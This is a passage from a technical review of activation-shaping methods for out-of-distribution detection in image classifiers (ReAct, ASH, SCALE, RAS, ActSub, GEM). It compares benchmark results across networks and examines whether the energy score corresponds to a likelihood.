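Suppose a network has five units, and two training images have the sorted activations (5, 3, 2, 1, 0) and (3, 3, 1, 1, 0). The profile is their average, (4, 3, 1.5, 1, 0). A test image produces the activations (0.5, 6, 0, 2, 1).

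| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Rank | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| New activation | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

RAS lowers the one very large activation and raises three moderate ones.

RAS uses only the order of the units, so an image with activations twice as large, (1, 12, 0, 4, 2), would get the same shaped vector and score. In a density estimate, a large gap between an image's sorted activations and the ID profile would normally indicate that the image is unfamiliar, but RAS removes that gap before computing the score.

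Guglielmo and Masana tested one version that only lowers activations above the profile and one that only raises those below it, to see which changes help. The table shows the average change in AUROC relative to the plain energy score, in percentage points.

| Setup | Lowering only | Raising only | Full RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +1.53 | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | +1.16 | +0.88 | +1.53 |
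| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | +1.01 | +1.86 | +2.45 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | +2.01 | +2.17 | +2.86 |

Lowering large activations and raising small ones both help on average, so suppressing large activations, as ReAct does, is not the only useful correction. Full RAS, which does both, performs best in three setups. On CIFAR-10, however, raising the small activations cancels most of the benefit of lowering the large ones.

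The energy scores also show a weakness in objectives based only on averages. On ImageNet, RAS makes the ID and OOD scores overlap less, although it reduces the gap between their averages from 4.85 to 4.39, which by itself would make detection worse. The overlap shrinks because both distributions become narrower, with the standard deviation falling from 4.38 to 3.12 for ID scores and from 2.48 to 1.87 for OOD scores. Sun and Li gave a similar explanation for DICE.

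RAS needs ID images but no labels, OOD data or tuning. The images need not come from the training set, and a small number is enough to improve on the plain energy score. Classification accuracy on ImageNet falls only from 76.17% to 76.04%.

Guglielmo and Masana say that RAS consistently improves whatever score they combine it with, but in their results it lowers ViM's ImageNet AUROC from 84.29% to 82.47%. ViM adds a measure of how far an activation vector lies from the main directions of variation in ID data. The drop may occur because RAS gives every vector the same length and so removes some of the information that ViM uses.

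### Splitting activations by the classifier's weights

RAS, like the rules before it, works on individual units. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead divide the activation vector according to how strongly each direction affects the logits. Their method, ActSub, begins with a singular value decomposition of the weight matrix:

W = UΣVᵀ

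The columns of V are perpendicular directions in activation space. Each has a singular value in Σ, the factor by which W stretches a movement in that direction. Directions with a singular value of zero do not affect the logits.

ActSub calls the k directions with the largest singular values decisive and the rest insignificant. Suppose a two-class network has the weights (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The singular values are 3, 1 and 0, and the directions are the three units. With k = 1, the activation vector (2, 2, 2) splits into a decisive part (2, 0, 0) and an insignificant part (0, 2, 2). Zöngür and colleagues choose k so that the two parts have nearly the same average length on the training images. This requires no OOD data.

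The method scores the two parts differently. For the decisive part, it applies a shaping method, usually SCALE, and computes the energy score. For the insignificant part, it measures the cosine similarity to the most similar images in a random tenth of the training set. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The final score is the product of the two scores, with an exponent λ that controls their balance.

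The argument for using the insignificant part is that it may keep more general information about the image. Training pushes activations towards the directions that separate the known classes, which can make even unfamiliar images look like members of those classes. It hardly affects the insignificant part, because those directions do not change the output.

The insignificant part can interfere with shaping, which is the reason to remove it first. Two activation vectors may give identical logits but have different largest entries, so ASH or SCALE would treat them differently.

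The table shows how the parts perform with the ResNet-50 on OpenOOD.

| Score | Near-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE, all activations | 81.36% | 59.76% | 96.53% | 16.53% |
| SCALE, decisive part | 84.90% | 56.39% | 93.58% | 29.31% |
| Similarity, insignificant part | 67.51% | 76.27% | 92.74% | 29.51% |
| ActSub, both | 84.24% | 52.60% | 96.96% | 14.29% |

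Restricting SCALE to the decisive part improves detection of near-OOD images but worsens detection of far-OOD images. The similarity score makes up for the decline. On Textures, for example, SCALE on the decisive part has an FPR95 of 43.48%, while the similarity score alone has 8.53%. Part of the far-OOD decline may occur because the decisive part of a non-negative vector can contain negative numbers, which make SCALE's ratio r unreliable.

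The ablations only partly support the argument about interference from directions that leave the logits unchanged. Removing just those directions raises near-OOD AUROC only from 81.36% to 81.68%. Nearly all of the gain comes from also removing directions that affect the logits weakly, so ActSub improves near-OOD detection mainly by discarding weak evidence about the classes.

The evidence is clearer for the similarity score. On far-OOD images, its AUROC is 92.74% with the insignificant part, 87.77% with the whole activation vector and 76.34% with the decisive part. The advantage shrinks when ActSub includes the shaped energy score, with an AUROC of 96.96% using the insignificant part and 96.00% using the whole vector. On near-OOD images, these two versions perform almost equally.

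ActSub requires more than the other methods. It must store activations from the training images for comparison at test time, and λ needs tuning on validation data because its best value varies between networks.

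## How large the gains are, and where they disappear

The ReAct, ASH and SCALE papers all rely heavily on one network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Shaping brings large gains on that network, and other researchers have reproduced them. On other networks the gains are often much smaller, and some methods make detection far worse than no shaping.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD images

Xu and colleagues compared the main methods on the OpenOOD v1.5 test sets for ImageNet with a ResNet-50. All the shaping methods in the table use the energy score.

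| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 76.02% | 85.23% | 65.67% | 51.47% |
| Energy score | 75.89% | 89.47% | 68.56% | 38.40% |
| ReAct | 77.38% | 93.67% | 66.75% | 26.31% |
| ASH-S | 79.63% | 96.47% | 62.03% | 16.86% |
| SCALE | 81.36% | 96.53% | 59.76% | 16.53% |

SCALE raises the energy score's AUROC by 5.5 points on near-OOD images and by 7.1 on far-OOD images. The difference is clearer in the share of ID-OOD pairs ranked in the wrong order, which falls by two thirds on far-OOD images (from 10.5% to 3.5%) but by less than a quarter on near-OOD images (from 24.1% to 18.6%). ReAct raises AUROC by 4.2 points on far-OOD images but only 1.5 on near-OOD images.

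The FPR95 figures show how hard near-OOD detection remains. They presumably follow OpenOOD's convention of treating OOD images as the positive class. If so, a system using SCALE would have to reject about 60% of familiar images to catch 95% of near-OOD ones.

The energy score is a weak baseline for near-OOD images. Softmax confidence does slightly better, and temperature scaling, which involves no shaping, does almost as well as ReAct. SCALE beats temperature scaling by 4.2 points on near-OOD images.

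Shaping looks better on the older four-set suite, which contains neither of the near-OOD sets. SCALE raises the average AUROC on that suite from 86.17% to 95.71% and lowers the FPR95 from 58.41% to 20.05%.

The OpenOOD results are reliable. Guglielmo and Masana repeated the test with the same network, and their averages across the five sets for ASH-S and SCALE were within 0.1 points of the original ones.

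### Test images that show training classes

Bitterwolf and colleagues found objects from the training classes in a large share of the images they sampled from SSB-hard and Textures, so some of the test images are not really OOD. This limits the AUROC of even an ideal detector that follows the class-based definition, because it could not distinguish those images from ID images and would wrongly rank about half of the pairs that contain them. On SSB-hard, where the share is 41.6%, the limit is 58.4% plus half of 41.6%, or 79.2%.

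| OOD set | Images showing a training class | Limit for an ideal detector | Energy AUROC | SCALE AUROC | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 41.6% | 79.2% | 72.08% | 77.35% | 5.3 |
| NINCO (near) | None intended | 100% | 79.70% | 85.37% | 5.7 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 2.5% | 98.8% | 90.63% | 98.02% | 7.4 |
| Textures (far) | 25.6% | 87.2% | 88.70% | 97.63% | 8.9 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 4.9% | 97.6% | 89.06% | 93.95% | 4.9 |

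The largest gain is on Textures, where even the plain energy score exceeds the limit. Both detectors must be giving low scores to many texture images that do show a training class, which the benchmark counts as correct. Part of the gain may therefore be unrelated to recognising new classes.

SCALE may not be a nearly ideal detector, even though its AUROC on SSB-hard is only 2 points below the limit. It may be accepting some images of new classes and rejecting some mislabelled images, and those rejections count as correct. AUROC is an average, so it doesn't show whether this is happening.

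SCALE also improves detection on the three cleaner sets, so contamination does not explain the gains in general. But the difference between near-OOD and far-OOD gains is less clear on these sets. SCALE gains slightly more on NINCO than on OpenImage-O, so its larger average gain on far-OOD images comes from iNaturalist and Textures.

### New classes and changed styles

An image can also look unfamiliar because of its style or quality rather than its class. The standard benchmark mostly avoids this problem by using ordinary test images as the ID set. Full-spectrum OOD detection, a harder version, adds images that show the training classes in a different style or quality and counts them as ID. A good detector should accept these images and still reject images of new classes.

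For the ImageNet ResNet-50, Guglielmo and Masana report that the energy score's average AUROC drops from 84.03% in the standard test to 66.67% in the full-spectrum test. ReAct drops from 87.15% to 73.64%, and ASH from about 89% to 76.25%. Shaping improves on the energy score by more in the full-spectrum test than in the standard one, but the shaped detectors are still much weaker than they were in the standard test.

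The methods barely work on SSB-hard, whose classes are closely related to the training classes. The AUROC there is 52.93% for the energy score, 55.34% for ReAct and 54.66% for ASH, close to the 50% of a random score. With a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-200, the energy score's AUROC is 47.56%, which means an image of a new class scores higher than an image from the widened ID set slightly more often than not.

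These results suggest that the scores respond to changes in appearance about as strongly as to closely related new classes. Shaping does not remove that confusion, but it does not seem to make classification more fragile. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the shaping methods barely changed accuracy on average.

These tests cover image corruptions and styles but not images altered deliberately to fool the detector, so they do not show how well a shaped score would withstand such attacks. They also do not cover inputs other than images.

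### Results on eight networks

The gains depend even more on the network than on the test images. Guglielmo and Masana compared shaping methods on eight trained networks, using the energy score and the OpenOOD test sets. The table shows the average AUROC for each method, including their own, RAS, which replaces each activation with the average ID activation of the same rank. For methods that need tuning, they report results at the best settings.

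| Training data and network | Can activations be negative? | Energy | ReAct | ASH-S | SCALE | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | No | 90.00% | 89.31% | 82.90% | 85.18% | 90.24% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | No | 80.15% | 80.52% | 81.52% | 81.29% | 82.09% |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | No | 87.51% | 88.13% | 90.51% | 90.29% | 89.51% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | No | 84.03% | 87.15% | 89.68% | 90.42% | 86.55% |
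| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | Yes | 76.76% | 84.27% | 56.18% | 59.05% | 83.78% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | Yes | 69.36% | 77.87% | 32.59% | 60.10% | 83.31% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | Yes | 59.36% | 80.85% | 26.86% | 65.22% | 84.86% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | Yes | 72.35% | 79.12% | 22.68% | 68.64% | 81.48% |

EfficientNet and ConvNeXt are newer convolutional networks than ResNet. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them with an architecture first developed for text.

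ASH-S and SCALE are the best methods on the ResNet-50 and among the worst on the four networks listed below it. The exception is ConvNeXt-B, where SCALE beats the energy score by 6 points, though the energy score is barely better than chance there. ReAct, the oldest of these methods, improves on the energy score in every row except CIFAR-10.

Guglielmo and Masana write that RAS outperforms every other method in all but one setup. This is true for FPR95 but not for AUROC, where ASH-S and SCALE outperform RAS on ImageNet-200 and ReAct outperforms it on EfficientNet-B0.

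A score with an AUROC far below 50% still separates ID from OOD images, but in the wrong order. With ASH-S on ViT-B/16, a random ID image outscores a random OOD image in only 22.68% of pairs. Reversing the score's sign would raise the AUROC to 77.32%, above the plain energy score's 72.35%. But a designer without OOD examples would not know to reverse it, and the same change on the ResNet-50 would lower the AUROC from 89.68% to 10.32%.

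The exact figures for ASH are uncertain. Guglielmo and Masana's supplementary tables list an unspecified version of ASH at 52.21% on ViT-B/16 and 70.86% on ConvNeXt-T. The ConvNeXt-T figure is slightly better than the energy score's and matches no version of ASH in their main comparison.

*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) provides a second set of measurements, which supports the main pattern for transformers. The results for each network are averaged over eight OOD sets, and the last row is for a different kind of vision transformer.

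| Training data and network | Energy | ReAct | ASH | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.3% | 80.4% | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-40-2 | 77.2% | 75.9% | 77.4% | 78.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 86.2% | 83.7% | 86.7% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 79.3% | 81.8% | 36.8% | 71.0% |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | 84.0% | 86.7% | 53.4% | 85.0% |

Only ASH fails on both transformers. ReAct improves on the energy score on both, and SCALE improves on it slightly on Swin-B, so Yang and colleagues' conclusion that activation-shaping methods collapse on both transformers is too broad. Averaged over the five networks, AUROC is 82.2% for ReAct, 80.6% for the energy score, 80.4% for SCALE and 66.4% for ASH. Someone who doesn't know in advance which of these networks a detector will run on therefore gains no AUROC on average by using SCALE instead of the energy score.

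### When activations can be negative

ASH-S and SCALE both multiply activations by exp(r), where r = Q/Q_p is the sum of all activations divided by the sum of the largest ones. After a ReLU, r is always at least 1. Guglielmo and Masana point out that it need not be in networks without a ReLU before the last layer. Negative activations can then cancel positive ones, which makes Q small or even negative.

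The following example compares three vectors with the same positive activations. With p = 80, Q_p is the sum of the two largest, 4 + 3 = 7.

| | After a ReLU | Some negative activations | Stronger negative activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation vector | (4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 3, 2, 1, 1, −1, −2, −2, −2, −3) | (4, 3, 2, 1, 1, −2, −3, −3, −4, −5) |
| Q | 11 | 1 | −6 |
| r | 1.57 | 0.14 | −0.86 |
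| exp(r) | 4.81 | 1.15 | 0.42 |
| exp(r) × 5 | 24.1 | 5.8 | 2.1 |

If the largest logit is 5 for each vector, SCALE changes it to roughly 24, 6 and 2, respectively. The third vector has the largest total absolute activation, but its logit shrinks. The ratio r now depends mainly on how far the positive and negative activations cancel, and no longer measures how evenly activity is spread over the units.

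Slightly negative activations are enough to harm detection. EfficientNet uses the SiLU activation function, which never falls below about −0.28, but a thousand activations of −0.1 would still subtract 100 from Q. SCALE lowers the AUROC on EfficientNet-B0 by almost 18 points.

Many transformers have a further problem because they apply layer normalisation just before the linear layer. This step subtracts the mean of the activation vector from every entry, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each unit. Before the scaling and offset, every image's activations sum to zero. Q therefore reflects the learned scales and offsets and the pattern of activations, and no longer measures how strongly the image activates the layer as a whole.

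This may also explain why SCALE does no harm on Swin-B. If r hardly varied between images, SCALE would rank them much as an unshaped logit score does. In tests on Swin-B by Yang and colleagues, SCALE has an AUROC of 85.0% and the largest logit alone has 85.2%, and both have an FPR95 of 44.8%. They do not report r, so this explanation is a guess.

### Pruning also fails on these networks

The ratio cannot be the whole explanation, because ASH-P only removes the smallest activations and does not use the ratio. Guglielmo and Masana still measured an AUROC for ASH-P of 31.68% on ConvNeXt-T, 16.89% on ConvNeXt-B and 22.32% on ViT-B/16, which is as bad as the results for ASH-S or worse. Their overview of methods nevertheless marks ASH-P as applicable to transformers.

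Yang and colleagues may also have tested ASH-P. They describe their version of ASH as setting activations below a percentile to zero, and its gain of 1.7 points on the ResNet-50 is close to the 1.4 points that Guglielmo and Masana found for pruning alone. If they did test ASH-P, both groups found that pruning alone reverses the ranking on ViT-B/16.

Part of the reason is that pruning the smallest activations removes different ones when there is no ReLU. After a ReLU, the smallest activations are those closest to zero, which usually contribute little. Without one, they are the most negative. In the second vector above, pruning at p = 80 removes the −3 along with the values near zero. If that unit has a weight of −2 for the predicted class, pruning removes a contribution of 6 to the logit, as much as an activation of 3 with a weight of 2 would add.

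This explains a loss of information but not a reversed ranking. For the ranking to reverse, the remaining activations must differ systematically between ID and OOD images. Guglielmo and Masana found that the sorted activations of OOD images differ strongly from the ID average at both ends in ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16, but they did not test whether these differences cause the reversal.

ReAct avoids most of these problems because it changes only activations above a limit and leaves negative ones alone. RAS also works without a ReLU, because sorting does not depend on whether the values are positive.

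Scaling can also work on these networks. AdaSCALE, an extension of SCALE, chooses a separate percentile for each image. It slightly perturbs the input and bases the percentile on how much the activations shift, since they tend to shift more for OOD images. In the comparison by Guglielmo and Masana, one version of AdaSCALE has an AUROC of 82.43% on ViT-B/16 and 85.79% on ConvNeXt-B, compared with 68.64% and 65.22% for SCALE. AdaSCALE needs an extra backward pass through the network for every image, while SCALE adds only about 5% to the time the energy score takes.

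The problem affects many current networks. Guglielmo and Masana list ten of the most accurate ImageNet models, and eight of them can have negative activations in the penultimate layer.

### Gains over a weak baseline

Gains over the energy score can also be misleading when the energy score itself does badly. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests on ViT-B/16, softmax confidence has an AUROC of 81.03%, which is almost 9 points better than the energy score, 2 points better than ReAct, and about level with RAS. On this network, shaping mostly makes up for the energy score's poor performance, which a designer could also avoid by using softmax confidence instead.

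The best detectors on ViT-B/16 do not use the logits. One is the relative Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far an activation vector lies from the nearest class average, adjusted for how ID activations normally vary, and compares this with the vector's distance to the ID data as a whole. It reaches 87.60% on ViT-B/16, about 6 points more than RAS. On the ResNet-50, it reaches only 82.63%, compared with 90.42% for SCALE.

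Shaping can also improve distance-based detectors, but a simpler change may produce most of the improvement. Guglielmo and Masana report that on a Swin transformer, RAS lowers the FPR95 of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance from 52.4% to 37.6%. Giving all activation vectors the same length, without changing their direction, lowers it to 38.9%. The gap between the two methods is larger on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, where the FPR95 is 41.0% with RAS and 46.2% with equal lengths.

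### Why the CIFAR-10 results disagree

The losses with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 contradict the original ASH results, in which ASH-S clearly improved detection on that dataset. The two sets of experiments used different networks, different OOD sets and possibly different percentiles. Negative activations cannot explain the losses, because the ResNet-18 has a ReLU before its last layer.

The DenseNet-101 and ResNet-18 results share three OOD sets, which allows a more direct comparison. The DenseNet-101 figures come from Xu and colleagues, who used the same network as the original ASH experiments. The ResNet-18 figures come from Guglielmo and Masana and are averages over three training runs.

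| OOD set | DenseNet-101, energy | DenseNet-101, ASH-S | ResNet-18, energy | ResNet-18, ASH-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.99% | 98.65% | 91.79% | 81.51% |
| Textures | 86.43% | 95.09% | 89.47% | 82.26% |
| Places365 | 91.64% | 88.34% | 89.25% | 84.13% |

On these three sets, ASH-S raises the average AUROC by 3.3 points with the DenseNet-101 and lowers it by 7.5 points with the ResNet-18, so the choice of OOD sets is not the main cause of the difference. Classification accuracy does not explain it either, since the two networks have similar accuracies on CIFAR-10, 94.53% and 95.06%.

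The percentile probably matters as well. Djurisic and colleagues used p = 95 for the DenseNet-101, while Guglielmo and Masana do not give the value behind their ResNet-18 result. They call their settings optimal, but a search over all percentiles should not have led to such a large loss. At p = 0, nothing is pruned and r equals 1 for every image, so ASH-S and SCALE both multiply all activations by the same number, e. The resulting score should rank images almost as the energy score (AUROC 90.00%) or the largest logit (89.90%) does, so a low enough percentile would have avoided nearly all of the loss. Presumably the search covered only higher percentiles, or a poor percentile scored best on the images used for tuning.

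ASH-S hurts detection on this ResNet-18 at the percentiles researchers normally consider, but not at every percentile. It is still unclear why the same range works well on the DenseNet-101. Nobody seems to have published whether OOD images activate the DenseNet-101's strongest units less than ID images do, as in the ResNet-18, or more, as in the ResNet-50.

The gains on CIFAR-100 are also unusually large with the DenseNet-101, where ASH-S raises the average AUROC from 77.39% to 87.76%, a gain of over 10 points. With a ResNet-18, Guglielmo and Masana measured a gain of 1.4 points, and Yang and colleagues found gains of 0.5 points or less for ASH with a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet. Even with the DenseNet-101, both SCALE and ASH-S make detection worse on Places365.

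### Choosing the percentile

These differences make the choice of p important, but a designer has to choose it before seeing the OOD inputs the system will meet. A poor choice can make detection worse. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, SCALE at p = 95 has a near-OOD FPR95 of 78.62% on the ResNet-50, 10 points worse than the unshaped energy score.

OpenOOD's separate tuning images keep designers from tuning a detector on the test set, but the settings they choose may not suit other OOD data. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned several detectors on different OOD sets from OpenOOD. The same detector's FPR95 could vary considerably with the tuning set, enough to change which detector ranked first. A published ranking therefore depends partly on which images the benchmark reserves for tuning.

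Artificial images are an alternative. Sun and colleagues chose ReAct's percentile using random noise, and Mondal and colleagues also consider ID images with small, almost invisible adversarial changes that increase the classifier's error. Both options still require choosing how strong the noise or the change should be. Mondal and colleagues found that the noise level significantly affected the results, although earlier papers do not discuss it.

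They propose using some of the training classes as OOD data instead:

1. Choose M training classes at random and set them aside.
2. Train a new network of the same architecture on the remaining classes.
3. Repeat this for several random choices of classes, and draw several sets of ID and OOD images for each network.
4. Search for the detector settings that work best on average across all these networks and sets.
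5. Repeat the procedure for different values of M, and keep the value that works best on newly drawn images.
6. Apply the settings to the original network, which was trained on all the classes.

The set-aside classes are OOD for the new networks but come from the same collection of images, so they resemble near-OOD data. Mondal and colleagues expect a detector that can separate such similar classes to handle more distant images too. The choice of M is a compromise, because setting aside too few classes gives a narrow sample of possible OOD data, while setting aside too many makes the new networks differ too much from the original.

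Mondal and colleagues report that this approach consistently beats noise and adversarial images for detectors with many parameters, but performs about the same for detectors with few. ReAct, ASH and SCALE each have only one parameter, so they probably benefit little. The procedure also gives up much of the convenience of a post-hoc method, because five random choices for each of three values of M would require training fifteen extra networks.

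It also assumes that settings chosen on the new networks suit the original one. This is more plausible than assuming that a percentile carries over from a different architecture, but the CIFAR-10 results show that even a common range of percentiles can fail. Whatever data a designer uses for tuning, the search should include no shaping as an option. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, no shaping beats ReAct, SCALE and every version of ASH at the settings Guglielmo and Masana report.

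## When a classifier's energy score is a likelihood

Most shaping methods end by computing the energy score S, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. Liu and colleagues, who introduced it, claimed that it is "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs". If that were true, a threshold on S would reject exactly the images that are improbable under the ID distribution.

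### The argument for the claim

The idea comes from *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), by Grathwohl and colleagues, which reads a classifier's logits as a model of the images as well as of the classes. An energy function E can define a density through the Gibbs distribution:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z is the integral of exp(−E) over all inputs, which makes the density integrate to one. If E = −S, then log p(x) = S(x) − log Z. Z is the same for every input, so it does not affect the ranking of inputs. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) and *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) repeat this argument.

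The formula turns S into a density, but that density need not resemble the one that produced the training images. If pixel values are bounded, so that Z is finite, the formula also turns −S into a density, which ranks all inputs in the opposite order.

Liu and colleagues therefore add an argument about training. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A small gradient step of size η on the logits raises the correct class's logit by η(1 − p_y) and lowers every other logit by η · p_j, where p_y and p_j are the softmax probabilities. The energy score then changes by about

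η · (p_y − Σ_k p_k²)

If the probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), S rises by 0.16η when the first class is correct and falls by 0.34η when the second is. S never falls when the network already ranks the correct class first, so training tends to raise S on images that the network classifies correctly. But the loss covers only training images, and it doesn't require S to be lower on improbable inputs or to rank the training images by how probable they are.

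### What cross-entropy leaves open

Cross-entropy depends on the logits only through the posterior, the probabilities of the classes given the activation vector a. Many networks have the same posterior but different energy scores. For example, adding the same vector v to every row of W adds v·a to every logit. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the posterior and the loss stay the same, but the energy score changes from S to S + v·a.

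Suppose a network has two activations and two classes, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and no constants b. Adding v = (−1, 0) to both weight vectors gives (0, 0) and (−1, 1).

| Activation vector | Class probabilities, both networks | S before | S after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 88%, 12% | 3.13 | 0.13 |
| (1, 2) | 27%, 73% | 2.31 | 1.31 |

The two networks classify identically and have the same loss on any data, but their energy scores rank inputs differently by familiarity. At most one ranking can match the true density.

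The same is true if the shift is any function c(x) of the input. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) describes this as an extra degree of freedom in the softmax function, and *ZeroPoint* (2026) compares it to gauge freedom in physics. The shift does not change which class scores highest, but it matters when deciding whether to reject an input, because that decision compares the energy with a fixed threshold.

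In practice, something has to determine v. The gradients of the loss for the rows of W always add up to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the rows. Weight decay, a common penalty on squared weights, shrinks that sum towards zero. If it reaches zero, and the constants b also add up to zero, the average logit is zero for every image, and

S = −(1/K) · Σ_k log p(k|a)

The energy score is then a function of the class probabilities alone. It contains more information than softmax confidence because it also reflects how small the other classes' probabilities are. But it gives the same score to any two inputs with the same class probabilities, however different their densities. Weight decay thus determines S for reasons unrelated to how common an input is.

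### Training the missing part

Grathwohl and colleagues use this freedom to build a joint energy-based model, JEM. It learns the density of the images together with the classes, so training does constrain the level of the logits. Liu and colleagues leave out the density objective because it is difficult and unstable to optimise. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, they compare the energy score of an ordinary classifier with JEM's likelihood. The energy score has an AUROC of 91% on SVHN, 87% on CIFAR-100 and 78% on CelebA, a set of photographs of faces. JEM's score is easier to justify as a likelihood, but it detects OOD images less well, with AUROCs of 67%, 67% and 75% on the same sets, although the two scores come from different networks.

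Liu and colleagues also propose fine-tuning the network with a set of OOD training images. An added loss pushes the energy of ID images below a margin m_in and that of the OOD images above a margin m_out. This lowers the average FPR95 from 33.01% to 3.32% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.60% to 47.55% on CIFAR-100. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the best possible solution satisfies

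S(x) = p(ID|x) · (m_out − m_in) − m_out

where p(ID|x) is the probability that x came from the ID training set and not from the OOD one. With margins of −23 and −5, for example, S would range from 5 to 23. Fine-tuning does determine the level of S, but the result depends on the ratio of two densities. An input that is rare among ID images can still score high if it is even rarer among the OOD training images.

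### The condition for a match

An ordinary classifier's energy score can equal the log-density up to a constant, but only if the activations have a particular distribution. Suppose that the density of class k has the form

p(a|k) = h(a) · exp(θ_k·a − A_k)

where h is the same function for every class, θ_k is a vector specific to the class, and A_k is a constant that makes the density integrate to one. Distributions of this form make up an exponential family. If class k supplies a share π_k of the images, Bayes' rule gives

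p(k|a) = π_k · exp(θ_k·a − A_k) / Σ_j π_j · exp(θ_j·a − A_j)

The factor h(a) has cancelled. A linear layer followed by softmax can represent this posterior exactly, with θ_k as row k of W and b_k = log π_k − A_k. Adding up the class densities, each weighted by π_k, then gives

log p(a) = S(a) + log h(a)

Adding the same number to every b_k only adds a constant. If training has also added a vector v to every row of W, the relation becomes

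log p(a) = S(a) − v·a + log h(a) + constant

Barring coincidences, S ranks inputs by density only if log h(a) − v·a is the same for every input. Training with cross-entropy alone cannot enforce this, because both terms cancel out of the posterior.

The extra terms also cannot be constant over all activation vectors. If they were, the density would be proportional to exp(S), a sum of exponentials of linear functions. That sum has an infinite integral over all vectors, so it cannot be normalized into a density. Even if activations are never negative, the integral is finite only when every weight in W is negative. An exact match therefore requires either restricting activations to a bounded set or adding log h(a) back to the score.

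### Gaussian classes and the GEM score

The most familiar example has Gaussian classes with different means μ_k and the same covariance matrix Σ. Expanding the square in the exponent of a Gaussian gives

−½(a − μ_k)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ_k) = −½aᵀΣ⁻¹a + μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹a − ½μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k

The last two terms are linear in a and can become a logit. The first is log h(a), and the energy score omits it.

*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) uses this expansion to show that a classifier can have exactly the right posterior while its energy score is not aligned with the density. Its example has a single variable and two equally common classes, with means 2 and −2 and variance 1. Weights of 2 and −2, with both constants equal to −2, give the correct posterior.

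| a | Density | Softmax confidence | S | S − a²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 50% | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 2 | 0.199 | over 99.9% | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.027 | over 99.9% | 6.00 | −2.00 |
| 6 | 0.00007 | over 99.9% | 10.00 | −8.00 |

The energy score keeps rising as *a* moves away from the data, while the density falls. Subtracting *a*²/2 from the score makes it rank points in the same order as the density. Weight decay would not correct the ranking, because the two weights already add up to zero.

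The missing term can vary much more than the energy score does. In a Gaussian model with 2,048 activations, this term, ½aᵀΣ⁻¹a, has a standard deviation of at least 32 across images of one class. Guglielmo and Masana measured a standard deviation of 4.4 for a ResNet-50's energy scores on ImageNet. If this network's activations were Gaussian, most of the differences in log-density between familiar images would come from the missing term.

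Morteza and Li restore the term in their GEM score (Gaussian mixture based energy measurement):

GEM(a) = log Σ_k exp(−½(a − μ_k)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ_k))

GEM is an energy score whose logits are minus half the squared Mahalanobis distances from the activation a to the class means. If the classes are equally common and the Gaussian model is correct, GEM equals log p(a) plus a constant, so thresholding GEM gives the same detector as thresholding the density. If some classes are more common, weighting each class's exponential term by its prior probability π_k gives the same result. GEM needs no retraining, because the means and covariance are estimated from the activations on training images.

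The results are mixed. Morteza and Li tested WideResNets on the six older CIFAR test sets. *CONJNORM* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2024) later compared the same two scores on four other networks, using the older test suites.

| Training data and network | Energy FPR95 | GEM FPR95 | Energy AUROC | GEM AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 33.01% | 37.21% | 91.88% | 93.23% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 73.60% | 57.03% | 79.56% | 82.67% |
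| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-101 | 26.55% | 29.56% | 94.57% | 92.14% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-101 | 68.45% | 49.31% | 81.19% | 86.45% |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 62.39% | 59.39% | 84.91% | 80.25% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 58.41% | 58.95% | 86.17% | 77.33% |

GEM clearly improves detection on CIFAR-100, but its AUROC is much worse than the energy score's on ImageNet. Its guarantee depends on the Gaussian model, which cannot be exactly right after a ReLU because a Gaussian variable can be negative. The covariance is also hard to estimate, since a layer with 2,048 activations has about 2.1 million distinct variances and covariances.

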